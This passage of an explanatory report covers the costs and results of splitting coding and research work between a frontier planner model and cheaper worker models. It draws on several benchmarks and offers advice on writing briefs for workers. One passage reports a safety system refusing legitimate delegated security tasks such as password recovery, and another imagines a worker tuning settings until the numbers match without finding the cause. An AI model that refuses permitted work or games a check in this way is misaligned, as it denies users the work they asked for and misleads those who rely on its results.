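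A research project contains both kinds of work. Reimplementing a method from a paper with reference code resembles Commit0. Finding out why a training loss climbs is closer to ProgramBench, because no one can write the fix before finding the cause. But in ProgramBench, checking something against the original program takes seconds, so a planner can repeat any doubtful check. A training run takes hours and its result varies with the random seed, so a cheap model's mistake in investigating one could go unnoticed for much longer.

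### Cursor's SQLite rebuild

In July 2026, Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, described a much larger job in Wilson Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. Swarms of agents rebuilt the database engine SQLite in the programming language Rust, working from SQLite's 835-page manual. The agents had no source code, no copy of SQLite to run, no official tests and no internet access. Planners split the goal into pieces, split those again where necessary, and made the design decisions, while workers wrote all the code.

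Lin's team tested the results on several million database queries with known answers. The agents didn't know this test suite existed. After four hours, the four mixes of models scored between 73% and 85%, and all eventually reached 100%. The text gives the lowest and highest costs, and The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* gives the others, taken from Cursor's chart.

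| Planner | Workers | Total cost | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 | Full test suite |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 | Full test suite |
| Claude Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 | Full test suite |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 | Full test suite |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on its own | – | $5,153 | Informal |
| Claude Fable 5 on its own | – | $20,057 | Informal |

Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every mix, and more than 90% in most. But in the cheapest mix, the Composer workers cost $411, which leaves about $928, or two-thirds of the total, for the Opus planner and its small share of the tokens. Halving the price of the workers would have cut the total by only about 15%, so larger savings in a system like this have to come from the planner.

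The Fable mix cost $895 more than the Opus mix, although its planner was slightly cheaper. Fable's price per token was about twice Opus's, but it used far fewer planning tokens. The extra cost came from the workers, which used several times as many tokens under Fable as under Opus. If the Fable planner cost no more than $928, its workers cost at least $1,306, more than three times what the same worker model cost under Opus.

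Lin doesn't explain the difference. Fable's shorter planning may have left the workers more to sort out themselves. They also ended up with 9,908 lines of engine code, compared with 4,645 in the Opus run, so they may simply have built a larger design. The difference may also have been chance, since Lin seems to describe only one run of each mix. Whatever the cause, the planner's cost can fall while the project's total cost rises.

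Cheaper workers saved money, but most of the difference in total cost between the GPT-5.5 run and the Opus mix came from the number of tokens. According to The Decoder, the GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens and the Opus mix used 2.6 billion. That is 5.7 times as many tokens, at only about 1.4 times the average price. The same article nevertheless attributes the difference between $9,373 for GPT-5.5's workers and $411 for Composer's almost entirely to price.

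Cursor has a commercial interest in the result. It sells Composer, and SpaceX, which now owns the Grok models, recently bought Cursor's parent company, so Lin calls Grok 4.5 "our" model. Lin's team left out GPT-5.6 Sol, the planner Samway and colleagues used, because it fell into runaway loops that the team had no time to fix. The solo runs of Opus and Fable were graded only informally, and Lin draws no conclusion about their quality. The saving over using one frontier model alone, about 74% for Opus, therefore assumes that the solo result was as good as the swarm's.

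### Why cheap implementers did better at Cursor

The experiments disagree partly because they compared different things. Samway and colleagues measured how much the score changed when a strong model used cheap implementers instead of working alone. Cursor had no formally graded solo run, so its cheap workers might also have done slightly worse than Opus by itself. Every mix of models in Cursor's experiment reached 100%, so the final scores can't rank them.

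The division of work also differed. Cursor's planners handed over all of the coding, while Samway and colleagues' planner kept the shared parts of the program and the integration for itself. Its Luna implementers used only 17% of the team's tokens. Cheap workers can't save much when they use so small a share, particularly if the planner then has to read and join what they wrote.

Four further explanations remain hypotheses, because nobody has tested them one at a time on the same large project.

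Cursor's workers may have done better because they had a more detailed specification. The SQLite manual describes the intended behavior in 835 pages, whereas ProgramBench leaves much of it for agents to discover. The Commit0 result fits this explanation, as do several experiments in which a strong model writes a plan and a weaker one carries it out.

*Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this on short programming problems with complete descriptions. On one set of problems, Qwen3.8-27B, the small model in the first section's price table, solved 58% on its own and 71% with plans written by GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol solved 67% with its own plans. Each attempt was final, so a good plan was enough when the problem was small and completely described. Poor plans from the older Qwen3.5-27B lowered Qwen3.8-27B's score to 51%.

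In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) tested plans for repairing real software. They kept the coding model and the harness fixed and changed only which model wrote the plan. Two models gained about 2 points from writing their own plans first. The researchers report that plans from other, stronger models brought gains larger than the losses from moving a model to an unfamiliar harness.

*Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) tests a task closer to AI research: writing the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a GPU. Plans from strong models consistently helped weak ones write working code, and helped more when both models came from the same family. Wang and colleagues found no general advantage in using one model for both planning and execution, so a shared family probably matters little.

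A detailed specification isn't always enough. Samway and colleagues instructed the planner to give each implementer the required behavior, the evidence for it, the files it owned and the tests to run, but Luna implementers still lowered the score. A specification can only contain what the planner knows, and on ProgramBench the planner had done all the investigating itself.

The most direct evidence is about the strength of the worker. With the same harness and instructions, Sol implementers raised the score by 1.6 points and Luna implementers lowered it by 1.4. Luna working alone scored 37.4 on ProgramBench, compared with Sol's 57.7. According to The Decoder, Composer 2.5 performs at about the level of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on benchmarks, though it costs only $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens.

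Wang and colleagues' smallest models also fell well short, even with Sol's good plans. Qwen3-4B solved 50% of the problems and Gemma-3-4B only 26%. Size alone was a poor guide to performance, because the older Qwen3-32B solved 54%, far fewer than the newer 27-billion-parameter model.

But Luna can also be a reliable implementer. In *Who Plans, Who Edits?*, Dai and Mohammadi (2026) used it to repair layout faults in analog computer chips. Luna alone fixed the layout in 1 of 11 runs. With GPT-6 Astra as planner, it succeeded in 16 of 17. When the two models swapped roles, they succeeded in 3 of 11. In this task, Luna chose each edit from a short menu, and standard engineering tools rechecked the layout after every change. A worker too weak to write part of an unfamiliar program may still be able to do a narrower step if the result is tested immediately.

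Those checks suggest repeated correction as another possible explanation. Cursor's workers wrote code for hours while compilers and reviewing agents caught some of their errors. When Samway and colleagues' planner delegated only implementation, it almost never sent work back to an implementer for revision.

*Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (Liu, 2026) gives some support for this idea from tests on 200 real software issues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 directed GPT-5-mini, which investigated each issue and wrote the code, with up to three attempts. The pair solved 62% of the issues, while Sonnet alone solved 60% and GPT-5-mini alone solved 51%. In a test on 50 issues, the best method gave the worker some freedom on its first attempt and exact corrections after that. It solved 64%, compared with 52% for strict instructions throughout and 54% for freedom throughout. Liu warns that results from identical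 set-ups can differ by 10 percentage points on samples this small.

Stronger models helped much less when they corrected a cheap model's work without directing it. When Sonnet only reviewed GPT-5-mini's finished work and sent back comments, the pair solved 53%, 2 points more than GPT-5-mini alone. On ProgramBench, the Sol planner that delegated all three stages to Luna returned to the same workers in nearly half of its delegations, but the team scored 58.1, about the same as Sol alone. A planner that can send work back evidently also needs to know what is wrong with it.

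The fourth possibility is time, which is the hardest to judge. The ProgramBench runs with Luna implementers lasted 3.5 minutes on average and cost 45 cents, while Cursor's swarms ran for more than four hours and cost over a thousand dollars. Some of Lin's runs scored low for hours before rising sharply, so an early cutoff might have made cheap implementers look much worse. Nobody has reported what Luna implementers would achieve on ProgramBench with a hundred times the budget. They might catch up with Sol, or only produce more code for Sol to repair.

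Worker strength and a complete specification look like the best explanations so far, and they probably work together, since a more complete specification leaves the worker less to work out. That would make implementation a good step to delegate in well-described parts of AI research, such as porting an evaluation or reimplementing a known baseline. It would be a poor step to delegate when details of the code determine what an experiment measures, unless the planner has already settled those details.

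### Questions to ask before delegating a step

- **Is the project short of facts or short of finished pieces?** If nobody knows why two evaluation scripts disagree, more investigators will help more than more implementers. If the planner has already specified twenty independent data loaders, cheap implementers are a better use of money.

- **Could the brief describe a correct result without leaving the worker a design decision?** "Reproduce this optimizer from these equations and match these reference values" passes. "Build a fair baseline" doesn't, because choosing what counts as fair is part of designing the experiment.

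- **Can one part change without affecting the others?** Dai and Mohammadi's amplifier had two faults, and fixing one could worsen the other. GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 fixed it in all nine runs when each worked alone, but in only one of ten when they passed instructions to a cheap model. A learning rate and a batch size can interact in the same way, so one model should usually choose both.

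- **What would catch a mistake, and how much would it cost by then?** A wrong line number costs the planner one more look. An evaluation example that slips into the training data can spoil a week of runs and still produce a good-looking score. Where a script can test the result, use the script before paying another model to review it. On ProgramBench, cheap verifiers added little.

- **Has this worker done this kind of step under this planner?** Luna's solo record on chip layouts would have ruled it out, and its record under Astra would have made it look excellent. It is worth trying the two models together first.

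- **How much of the worker's result will the planner have to read again?** A large patch may save nothing if the planner has to study every line before accepting it.

- **Could one mid-priced model do the whole job?** In Dai and Mohammadi's main tests, it was the cheapest reliable choice on all three designs. Repairing one of them cost $1.19 with Astra alone, $0.58 with Astra directing Luna, and $0.28 with the mid-priced GPT-6 Sol alone.

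## Calculating the saving and testing it against one frontier model

Handing steps to a worker model saves money only if the worker's fees, plus the cost of briefs, reports and repairs, come to less than the frontier model would have cost for the same steps.

### A formula for relative cost

Let the cost of the whole task be 1 when the frontier model does everything. A share *d* of that cost goes on the steps that the planner will delegate, so the planner still pays 1 − *d* for the rest. The delegated steps bring three new costs, each counted as a fraction of what the frontier model would have spent on them:

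- The worker's bill is *r* · *k*. Here *r* is the worker's price divided by the frontier model's price for the same mix of tokens, and *k* is the number of tokens the worker uses for each token the frontier model would have used.
- Writing briefs and reading reports costs *h*.
- Redoing failed work costs *q*.

The relative cost of the task is then

(1 − *d*) + *d*(*r* · *k* + *h* + *q*).

The saving is *d*(1 − *r* · *k* − *h* − *q*). It cannot exceed *d*, and it becomes a loss when *r* · *k* + *h* + *q* exceeds 1.

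*d* is a share of cost, which can differ greatly from the share of steps. For example, delegating one long read early in the run removes much more than one step's share of the cost.

The 100-step run from the first section costs $3.26 on Claude Fable 5.2. The table shows the calculations for two ways of delegating part of that run. The price ratios come from the first section's price list, and the other inputs are assumptions.

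| | Investigation to the small Qwen model | Implementation to Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated share *d* | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Price ratio *r* | 0.018 | 0.34 |
| Extra tokens *k* | 3 | 1.5 |
| Briefs and reports *h* | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Redone work *q* | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| *r* · *k* + *h* + *q* | 0.25 | 1.16 |
| Relative cost | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| Cost of the run | $1.80 | $3.52 |

Delegating the investigation saves $1.46, even though Qwen uses three times as many tokens as Fable would. Even a free worker would lower the relative cost only from 0.55 to 0.52, so further cuts to Qwen's price would save little. Raising the delegated share *d* to 0.8 would lower the relative cost much further, to 0.40.

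Delegating the implementation costs 26 cents more than leaving it with the planner. Sonnet is cheaper than Fable, but the planner has to describe the design, read the whole patch and rewrite about a third of it. Mane calls part of this problem a "verification tax". If the reviewing model reads everything the worker read, delegation has only moved the tokens to the reviewer, and *h* approaches 1. He advises giving the reviewer the change and the specification, but not the session that produced them.

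*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a formula of the same form for people who delegate work to AI. There, *q* is the chance that the AI fails multiplied by the chance that the person notices. A careless check lowers *q* and so makes delegation look cheaper, as it does in a cascade. Multiplying the relative cost by the frontier model's success rate and dividing by the team's corrects for this. If delegating the investigation lowered the success rate from 60% to 54%, the relative cost per correct result would be 0.61 instead of 0.55.

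### Delegent's savings on coding tasks

The best measurements so far come from Delegent, the system described at the start of the first section. Gu and Lin ran it with GPT-6.1-Sol as the planner and Qwen3.8-27B-FP8 as the worker on three sets of coding tasks with hidden tests. Of the three sets, DeepSWE has the longest tasks and SWE-bench Verified has the shortest.

| Task set | Solved by Sol alone | Solved with Qwen worker | Cost per task, Sol alone | Sol's cost with worker | Total with Qwen's API price |
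|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (50 tasks) | 46 | 46 | $0.24 | $0.11 | $0.14 (57%) |
| SWE-bench Pro (75) | 63 | 63 | $0.62 | $0.23 | $0.27 (43%) |
| DeepSWE (50) | 29 | 29 | $2.11 | $0.70 | $0.81 (38%) |

With MiniCPM5-2B, a model small enough for a laptop, the system solved 47, 62 and 30 tasks, and Sol's cost on DeepSWE fell to $0.71. This weaker worker mainly needed more calls, 106 per DeepSWE task compared with 82 for Qwen.

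"Sol alone" can still involve several instances of Sol, because the harness, Claude Code, already lets a model start subagents that run on the same model. Sol did so on 98% of DeepSWE tasks, and these subagents made up 53% of its cost, or about $1.12 per task. Delegent moved their work to Qwen, which cost about 10 cents. That change accounts for 80% of the drop in Sol's cost.

The rest of the saving came from the planner doing less work itself. Sol took 46 turns per task instead of 84. It read and edited code about as often as before, but it ran the tests once or twice instead of about eight times, and it no longer made 23 calls per task to keep a task list and message its subagents. Meanwhile, Qwen made about 24 code searches per task, read about 30 files or parts of files, ran the tests 12 times and wrote a few throwaway scripts.

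### How much of the saving came from the instruction

Delegent gives the planner a short instruction to delegate investigation and verification, make the code changes itself, ask for brief reports and keep no task list. Gu and Lin ran the 50 DeepSWE tasks with and without the instruction.

| Planner and worker | Solved | Cost charged by Sol | Planner's turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Without the instruction* | | | |
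| Sol and Sol | 29 | 100% | 84 |
| Sol and Qwen | 28 | 55% | 101 |
| Sol and MiniCPM | 22 | 51% | 90 |
| *With the instruction* | | | |
| Sol and Sol | 34 | 60% | 52 |
| Sol and Qwen | 29 | 33% | 46 |
| Sol and MiniCPM | 30 | 34% | 48 |

Without the instruction, the MiniCPM worker cut the number of solved tasks from 29 to 22. Adding the instruction eliminated this loss, probably because the planner did the main coding itself and gave MiniCPM only narrow jobs. That fits Samway and colleagues' finding that cheap workers helped when they investigated but slightly hurt results when they implemented.

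Gu and Lin attribute three fifths of the saving to the instruction and two fifths to the cheaper worker. The two effects overlap, so the split depends on which change comes first. Adding the instruction first removes 40 points of cost, and switching to Qwen then removes another 27. Switching to Qwen first removes 45 points, and the instruction then removes 22.

The Sol-and-Sol run with the instruction is also a fairer baseline than Sol with ordinary instructions. It cost about $1.27 per task, so moving the subagents to Qwen lowered the total by 36%, compared with 62% in the headline comparison. The Sol-and-Sol run also solved five more tasks. Each solved task cost $3.64 for Sol with ordinary instructions, $1.86 with instructed Sol workers, and $1.39 with Qwen workers. Someone who already gives a frontier model good instructions should expect the cheap worker to save about a quarter on each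 solved task.

These runs also give a rough estimate of *h* + *q*. If Qwen took over exactly the 53% of the cost that Sol's subagents had incurred, Sol's own bill would fall to 47%. Without the instruction, it fell only to 55%. The 8-point difference would be the cost of briefing, reading and redoing, which makes *h* + *q* about 0.15. With the instruction, the bill fell to 33%, which is lower than the formula allows for that delegated share. The formula assumes the planner does the rest of its work as before, but the instruction changed how it did that work too.

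### Short tasks, other planners and waiting time

Delegation saves less on short tasks because there is less work to hand over. On tasks where Sol alone needed fewer than 25 calls, delegation cut Sol's cost to about 60% of the original, but raised it on 11% of them. On tasks where Sol alone needed more than 200 calls, delegation cut Sol's cost to about a quarter and never raised it. The difference is larger in dollars. After counting Qwen's API price, delegation saved about 10 cents on a SWE-bench Verified task and $1.30 on a DeepSWE task. A research group can therefore look through its logs for long runs and try delegation on those first.

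Claude Opus 5.5 saved less than Sol as planner. On DeepSWE, its own cost fell to 69% of its cost when working alone, before counting the worker. Sol works in a long loop of editing, testing and fixing, and it handed over about 94 turns per task, mostly after its first edit. Opus plans before it acts. Alone, it took only 18 turns and made its first edit at turn 7. It delegated mainly to learn about the code before editing, handing over about 21 turns, and its own turns fell to 13. In the formula, *d* was small because Opus had already avoided much of the work that Sol could hand over. Opus solved 34 tasks alone and an average of 38 with the two workers, so the workers may have been more useful for quality than for cost.

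Delegation also raised the median DeepSWE task time from 25 minutes to 38 with Qwen, and short tasks took about twice as long. These times depend on the worker's hardware, which in these tests was a mix of shared GPUs. The delay hardly matters before an overnight training run, but it would annoy a researcher waiting for a small fix.

On 694 search questions, Sol answered 663 correctly both alone and with Qwen, and using Qwen cut Sol's cost to 41% of what it was alone. This figure leaves out Qwen's own cost, because the search logs did not record token counts for each call. That cost could cancel the saving, since delegation cut Sol's cost by 5.4 cents per question but Qwen made an average of 194 calls per question. At API prices, the total would fall only if each call cost less than a third of what it did in the coding runs. Qwen answered without reasoning on search, which makes its calls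 cheaper, but nobody has shown that they were cheap enough. A group with an idle GPU would probably still save money.

### What 50 tasks can show about "no loss"

The equal totals of 29 solved tasks with and without delegation are limited evidence that delegation doesn't reduce success. Delegation may have caused some tasks to fail and others to succeed, and another run of the same system would give a different total. If ten of the 50 tasks came out differently, five in each direction, the 95% interval for the change in success would run from about −12 to +12 percentage points. The result would then be compatible with a true loss of six tasks in 50, about a fifth of the 29 that Sol solved.

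Combining all three coding sets narrows the range because there are more tasks, and the system solved 138 of 175 both ways. The search result is more precise, with an interval of roughly 2 points either side even if one ignores the pairing of questions. But Sol alone answered 96% of those questions, so the result is weak evidence about harder work.

The drop to 22 with MiniCPM is also less certain than it looks in the table. Suppose 14 tasks had a different result with the instruction, 11 better and 3 worse. Chance alone would produce a gap of eight or more about 6% of the time. The explanation that a very weak worker needs narrow subtasks is plausible on other grounds, but this experiment alone does not establish it.

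Fifty tasks provide much stronger evidence about cost than about quality. Sol's bill fell by two thirds on DeepSWE and by more than half on the other two coding sets, far more than an average over 50 tasks usually varies. Gu and Lin claim only that quality did not fall. They drew their tasks from those that every system finished without an infrastructure failure, so the results exclude any extra failures of this kind that a second model might cause.

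In research, a small drop in reliability can outweigh the saving from delegation. Delegating the investigation in the worked example saves $1.46. If it raised the chance of spoiling a $50 training run by 3 percentage points, the expected loss would be $1.50. A test on 50 tasks would almost certainly fail to detect an increase that small.

Small differences in performance can take many runs to detect. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports two sessions of the same baseline on 128 coding tasks, with four runs per task. One session succeeded in 103 of its 512 runs and the other in 97. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2-point gain on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified takes about nine complete runs, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36.

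### Where delegation cost more

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Jain, 2026) found that delegation raised costs and lowered the pass rate. Claude Opus 5.5 either did five small TypeScript tasks itself or delegated the implementation to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder model on local hardware. Working alone, Opus passed all 15 trials at $0.136 each. Two versions of delegation passed 12 and 14 of 15 trials, and their Opus usage cost $0.214 and $0.199 per success, respectively.

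These figures leave out the worker's cost, so they correspond to *r* = 0. Opus still cost 26% to 37% more per trial than when it did everything, so *h* + *q* was above 1. Opus used more tokens explaining a 14-cent job, checking the result and repairing it than it would have used doing the job itself.

Jain then tried a second set of 15 tasks with one attempt per delegation, a two-minute limit and strict rules about the form of the answer. Opus alone passed 45 of 45 sessions. With Nemotron Cascade 2 as the worker, the pair passed 12 and spent 8.6 times as much per success. Some of the failures came from the rules, which disallowed 13 answers for changing function parameters. Seven of those passed the hidden tests when Jain ran them later. Counting all seven as successes would still leave the pair more than five times as expensive per success.

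Using the same model in both roles removes the price advantage. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compares a single agent with a planner-executor pair running on one model. With one of the models tested, the pair cost 43% more per task ($0.80 against $0.56). Splitting the roles helped weaker models modestly, but the single agent was always better value.

Quesma, a software company, ran a larger test with four Claude models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Fable 5 planned, under instructions not to edit files. Haiku 4.5 explored, Opus 5 implemented, and Sonnet 5 reviewed the work when Fable called it. The system made five attempts at each task and succeeded in 78% of them, for a total of $1,178. It ranked seventh on the leaderboard. The top entry, a single model, scored 83.8% at about half the cost. Per solved attempt, the system cost $3.39 and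 the top entry roughly $1.60.

The design nearly guaranteed a high bill because Fable had to delegate every change, so *d* was close to 1, and the work went to another expensive model. Opus accounted for 58% of the spending. Quesma expects a cheaper implementer to reduce the cost to a fraction. But an implementer at half of Opus's price would still leave a bill of about $836, even if it used no more tokens and failed no more often. A free one would leave about $495, not far below the top entry's total cost. The cache also helped less than it might have, supplying only 48% of the input, whereas it supplied nearly all of the planner's input in Delegent's coding runs.

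Delegation also caused failures that a single agent would have avoided. On three security tasks, such as recovering a password, the safety system refused Opus's delegated subtask every time. When Quesma gave Opus the same tasks directly, it solved them in all six attempts. The brief may have left out the context that made the request look legitimate, though Quesma couldn't confirm the cause.

Quesma also found that attempts with three to five hand-offs succeeded 90% of the time at $2.41 each, while those with six or more succeeded 50% of the time at $9.51. A difficult task can cause both the extra hand-offs and the failure, so these figures don't support the cap on hand-offs that Quesma recommends. Unreviewed work succeeded 43% of the time, against 91% for reviewed work, but the planner sent for review mostly work that it considered finished, so review may not explain the difference. Quesma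 did not run Fable or Opus alone on the full set in the same set-up, so the leaderboard comparison mixes the effect of delegation with differences between models.

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) shows that such comparisons can mislead. It tested nine models on 160 bookkeeping tasks. Raising the budget per task generally raised scores, but within a given budget, models tended to score lower on the tasks where they spent more, probably because those tasks were harder.

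Eight of the models also ran in a second harness that let them start subagents to read files. Models that delegated more often did not consistently gain more.

| Model | Runs with subagents | Subagents per task | Change in score with the second harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 89% | 4.9 | −0.8 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 69% | 2.3–3.2 | +7.5 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 37–40% | 1.1–1.4 | −2.8 |

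Only Grok's gain remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. GLM-5.2 delegated nearly as often as Fable, but its score changed by less than a point, so the number of delegations is a poor sign of whether delegation is working. The second harness also blocked repeated tool calls and limited the list of tools, so even Grok's gain may not have come from delegation. Benchek and colleagues measured quality here, and their data don't show whether cheaper subagents would have saved money. The best models usually found the right documents and then reasoned wrongly from them, a problem that more reading by subagents does little to fix. Accounting resembles the analysis stage of research in this respect.

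### A test for one's own project

The published savings vary too much with the planner, the worker and the length of the task for a research group to use them to predict its own. A group can run its own comparison as follows.

1. Collect tasks from finished projects whose correct outcome is now known, such as porting an evaluation, finding the cause of a failed run or reproducing a baseline. Include short and long ones. Write down beforehand what counts as an accepted result, and keep a few tasks aside for drafting the instructions. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) describes the same precaution, with one main comparison chosen before the researchers saw any results.

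2. Use the same harness, tools, time limit and budget throughout. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, found that the harness alone can change the cost of a task by a factor of 2.6 while barely changing accuracy. The budget can even reverse a ranking. In Benchek and colleagues' test, Fable 5 scored 11.8% with a limit of $1 per task and Muse Spark 47.2%, but with a limit of $50 Fable was ahead.

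3. Run the frontier model alone first, about three times on every task. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) uses three baseline runs in this way to measure the ordinary variation before judging any method of saving money.

4. Change one thing at a time, in the order of the table below. The last column shows where Delegent's DeepSWE results would fit.

| Set-up | Planner | Worker | What the comparison isolates | Delegent: solved, total cost |
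|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Frontier, ordinary instructions | None, or the same model | The baseline | 29, 100% |
| B | Frontier, delegation instructions | The same model | Instructions (B against A) | 34, 60% |
| C | Frontier, delegation instructions | Cheap model | The cheap worker (C against B) | 29, 38% |
| D | Cheaper planner, same instructions | Cheap model | The planner (D against C) | – |
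| E | Mid-priced model alone | None | Whether a second model is necessary | – |

5. Add a single-agent run that costs the same as the team. *SwarmBench* (2026) lets one Claude Haiku 4.5 agent keep revising until it has spent as much as a team of Haiku agents. The extra budget helped on most of the four kinds of task, but the team stayed ahead on three. When the team is the cheaper side, the equivalent is to lower the frontier model's effort setting until the costs match.

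6. Count everything. For each call, multiply the uncached input, cache writes, cache reads and output by their separate prices, for every model. Charge a local worker at an API price or at the cost of its GPU, as *Scrouting* (2026) does. That system used a 7-billion-parameter model to explore each repository before a larger model fixed the fault. It solved 159 of 266 tasks, against 158 for the best single model, at about a fifth of the cost per solved task with the entire GPU bill included. For research, add the GPU time of any training run that the group had to repeat.

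7. Divide the total cost by the number of accepted results, keeping the failures in the total. Give the median time per task as well, and the 95% interval for every difference.

The group should decide in advance what to do with interrupted runs. A spending limit stopped 16 of Jain's sessions before any model had started, and he replaced them. Counting them as failures would have changed the results from 45 and 12 successes to 37 and 8.

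*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends calculating the intervals by averaging the repeated runs of each task into one score, then comparing the set-ups task by task. Treating five runs of one task as five separate tasks makes the result look more certain than it is. Zhou (2026) found in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* that endless repetition could narrow the interval for a model's score on one coding benchmark by at most 23%. After two or three runs, money is better spent on new tasks.

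Even then, few groups will have enough tasks. If a fifth of the tasks come out differently between two set-ups, a group needs about 150 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point loss, and about 620 for a 5-point loss. Cost is easier to measure, though still noisy. Park and colleagues ran five tasks 100 times each with and without a change to the harness, and the interval for the change in cost was almost 7 points wide.

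Thirty tasks are enough for a group to establish whether delegation halves its bill but too few to establish that quality is unchanged, so the group should read every case that the frontier model got right alone and the team got wrong. If the worker missed a file in three of them, a better brief may help. If the planner accepted an experiment that didn't test the question, the group should stop delegating that kind of step, regardless of the average.

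The test also needs repeating, because prices and models change within months. Mane suggests monitoring each model between tests by tracking its tokens, its cost and the share of its output accepted without changes. A falling acceptance rate can show that a worker has become less reliable before a bad result gets through.

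## Writing instructions for workers and combining their work

A worker starts with only the planner's brief and has to find any other context with its tools. Leaving something important out of the brief can lead to failed or repeated work, which makes delegation expensive.

### What a worker doesn't know

Suppose a worker in the penalty-term project has to make the evaluation script faster. If it isn't told that the project measures how much text the model memorizes, it may test fewer passages and leave too few memorized ones to count. If it isn't told that the planner decided to leave the shared loss function alone, it may move the penalty there to tidy the code. If it isn't told that another worker has just found duplicates among the test passages, it will keep using them.

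Workers also make choices that their instructions don't cover. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines two workers building a copy of Flappy Bird. One makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the other makes a bird that moves nothing like the original. Copying the full request into both workers' instructions would help, but the bird and the background could still clash because neither worker sees the other's choices.

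*AppSci-Bench* (2026) measures how often briefs omit something essential in a system where a planner builds AI agents and hands the coding to workers. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the planner knew the name of a required data field but left it out of every brief, even though it had been instructed to include relevant context. The problem was most common in compliance review, where the affected builds scored 0.18 on average and the others 0.44. Harder builds may have had both more omissions and lower scores, so the omissions may not explain the whole gap. A single agent avoids the problem by reading the required fields from a file, and a planner could do nearly as well by naming that file in the brief.

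Information also gets lost when workers report back to the planner. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes a search worker that couldn't open a web page because the site bars robots. The worker didn't report this, so the planner kept sending requests that failed for the same reason.

Yan's solution in 2025 was to share the full record of every agent's work. Sending the first section's 109,000-token context to the small Qwen model on each of 30 calls would cost less than two cents at Chutes' prices. But Gu and Lin limited Qwen to 131,000 tokens, so the history would leave little room for the work. Yan also noted in 2026 that models tend to make worse decisions as their context grows.

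*Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a middle course, used in a project that writes proofs a computer can check. The planner attaches selected notes to the brief, such as a list of statements known to be false, with counterexamples. It can also attach an earlier worker's memo listing useful results from a proof library, so the next worker doesn't have to search again. A machine-learning project could keep similar notes on failed settings and known faults in the data.

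### A brief for comparing two training runs

Suppose the researcher trains the baseline model again on new machines, and its loss comes out higher than before. A poor brief would be:

> Find out why the new baseline run is worse than the old one and fix it.

The worker has to guess which runs and which loss the planner means. It doesn't know how large a difference is normal, or what the planner has already checked. "Fix it" also permits changes to the training code, so the worker might adjust settings until the numbers match without ever finding the cause. A better brief would be:

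> **Objective:** Find the most likely reason run base-07 has a higher validation loss than run base-03. We need to know whether base-07 can serve as the baseline for the penalty experiment.<br>
> **Facts:** Both runs should use configs/base.yaml, seed 1 and the same data. At step 20,000, the validation loss is 2.91 for base-03 and 3.02 for base-07. Repeated runs usually differ by less than 0.01. The logged learning rates match, so don't check them again. base-07 used newer GPUs and a newer version of the data loader.<br>
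> **Limits:** Don't edit the repository or the run folders. Don't start a training run.<br>
> **Tools:** Read the logs, saved settings and Git history. You may write short scripts in /tmp to load and compare the first 100 batches of each run.<br>
> **Report:** Write at most 200 words. Give the earliest clear difference between the runs, with file paths and line numbers or log entries. Separate what you observed from what you infer, and list anything you couldn't check.<br>
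> **Stop:** Return when you find a difference that could explain the gap, or after 40 tool calls. Return at once if a log is missing or if the saved settings show the runs were never meant to match.

Writing this costs the planner about a cent at Claude Fable 5.2's output price.

The brief gives the worker facts specific to the project, such as the normal variation between runs. It doesn't explain how to read a log, because *Towards self-driving codebases* (Lin) recommends leaving out what the model already knows how to do. Lin's team at Cursor also found that limits worked better than reminders. For example, "No partial implementations" had more effect than telling agents to remember to finish. Giving numbers also helped. Agents told to create "many tasks" made only a few, while agents given a range of 20 to 100 produced much more ambitious plans. These are one team's impressions, without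 measurements.

A brief can also be too detailed. Lin warns that a model given a list of specific actions tends to focus on those actions and neglect the wider aim. At Cognition, Yan found that planners gave overly prescriptive instructions, which backfired when the planners didn't know the code well. The brief above therefore defines the question but lets the worker choose the order of the search.

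The worker also needs permission to return before finishing the job. In *RobotUse* (2026), where workers pursue a robot's subgoals, a worker returns when it has reached the subgoal or when further progress would require rethinking the subgoal. It reports why it stopped and any unresolved issues. Workers in Lin's system also report concerns and departures from the plan, which the planner would otherwise learn about much later.

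Besides writing briefs, the planner has to decide which tasks to delegate and when to reuse a worker. A prompt that Park and colleagues reproduce instructs the planner to do the step it needs next itself and delegate side tasks that can run at the same time. The instructions in *MS-Eval* (2026) tell it to return to an earlier worker when that worker already has the relevant context. For example, if the planner needed more detail about the data loader, it could go back to the same worker instead of writing another full brief.

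### Delegent's short and long briefs

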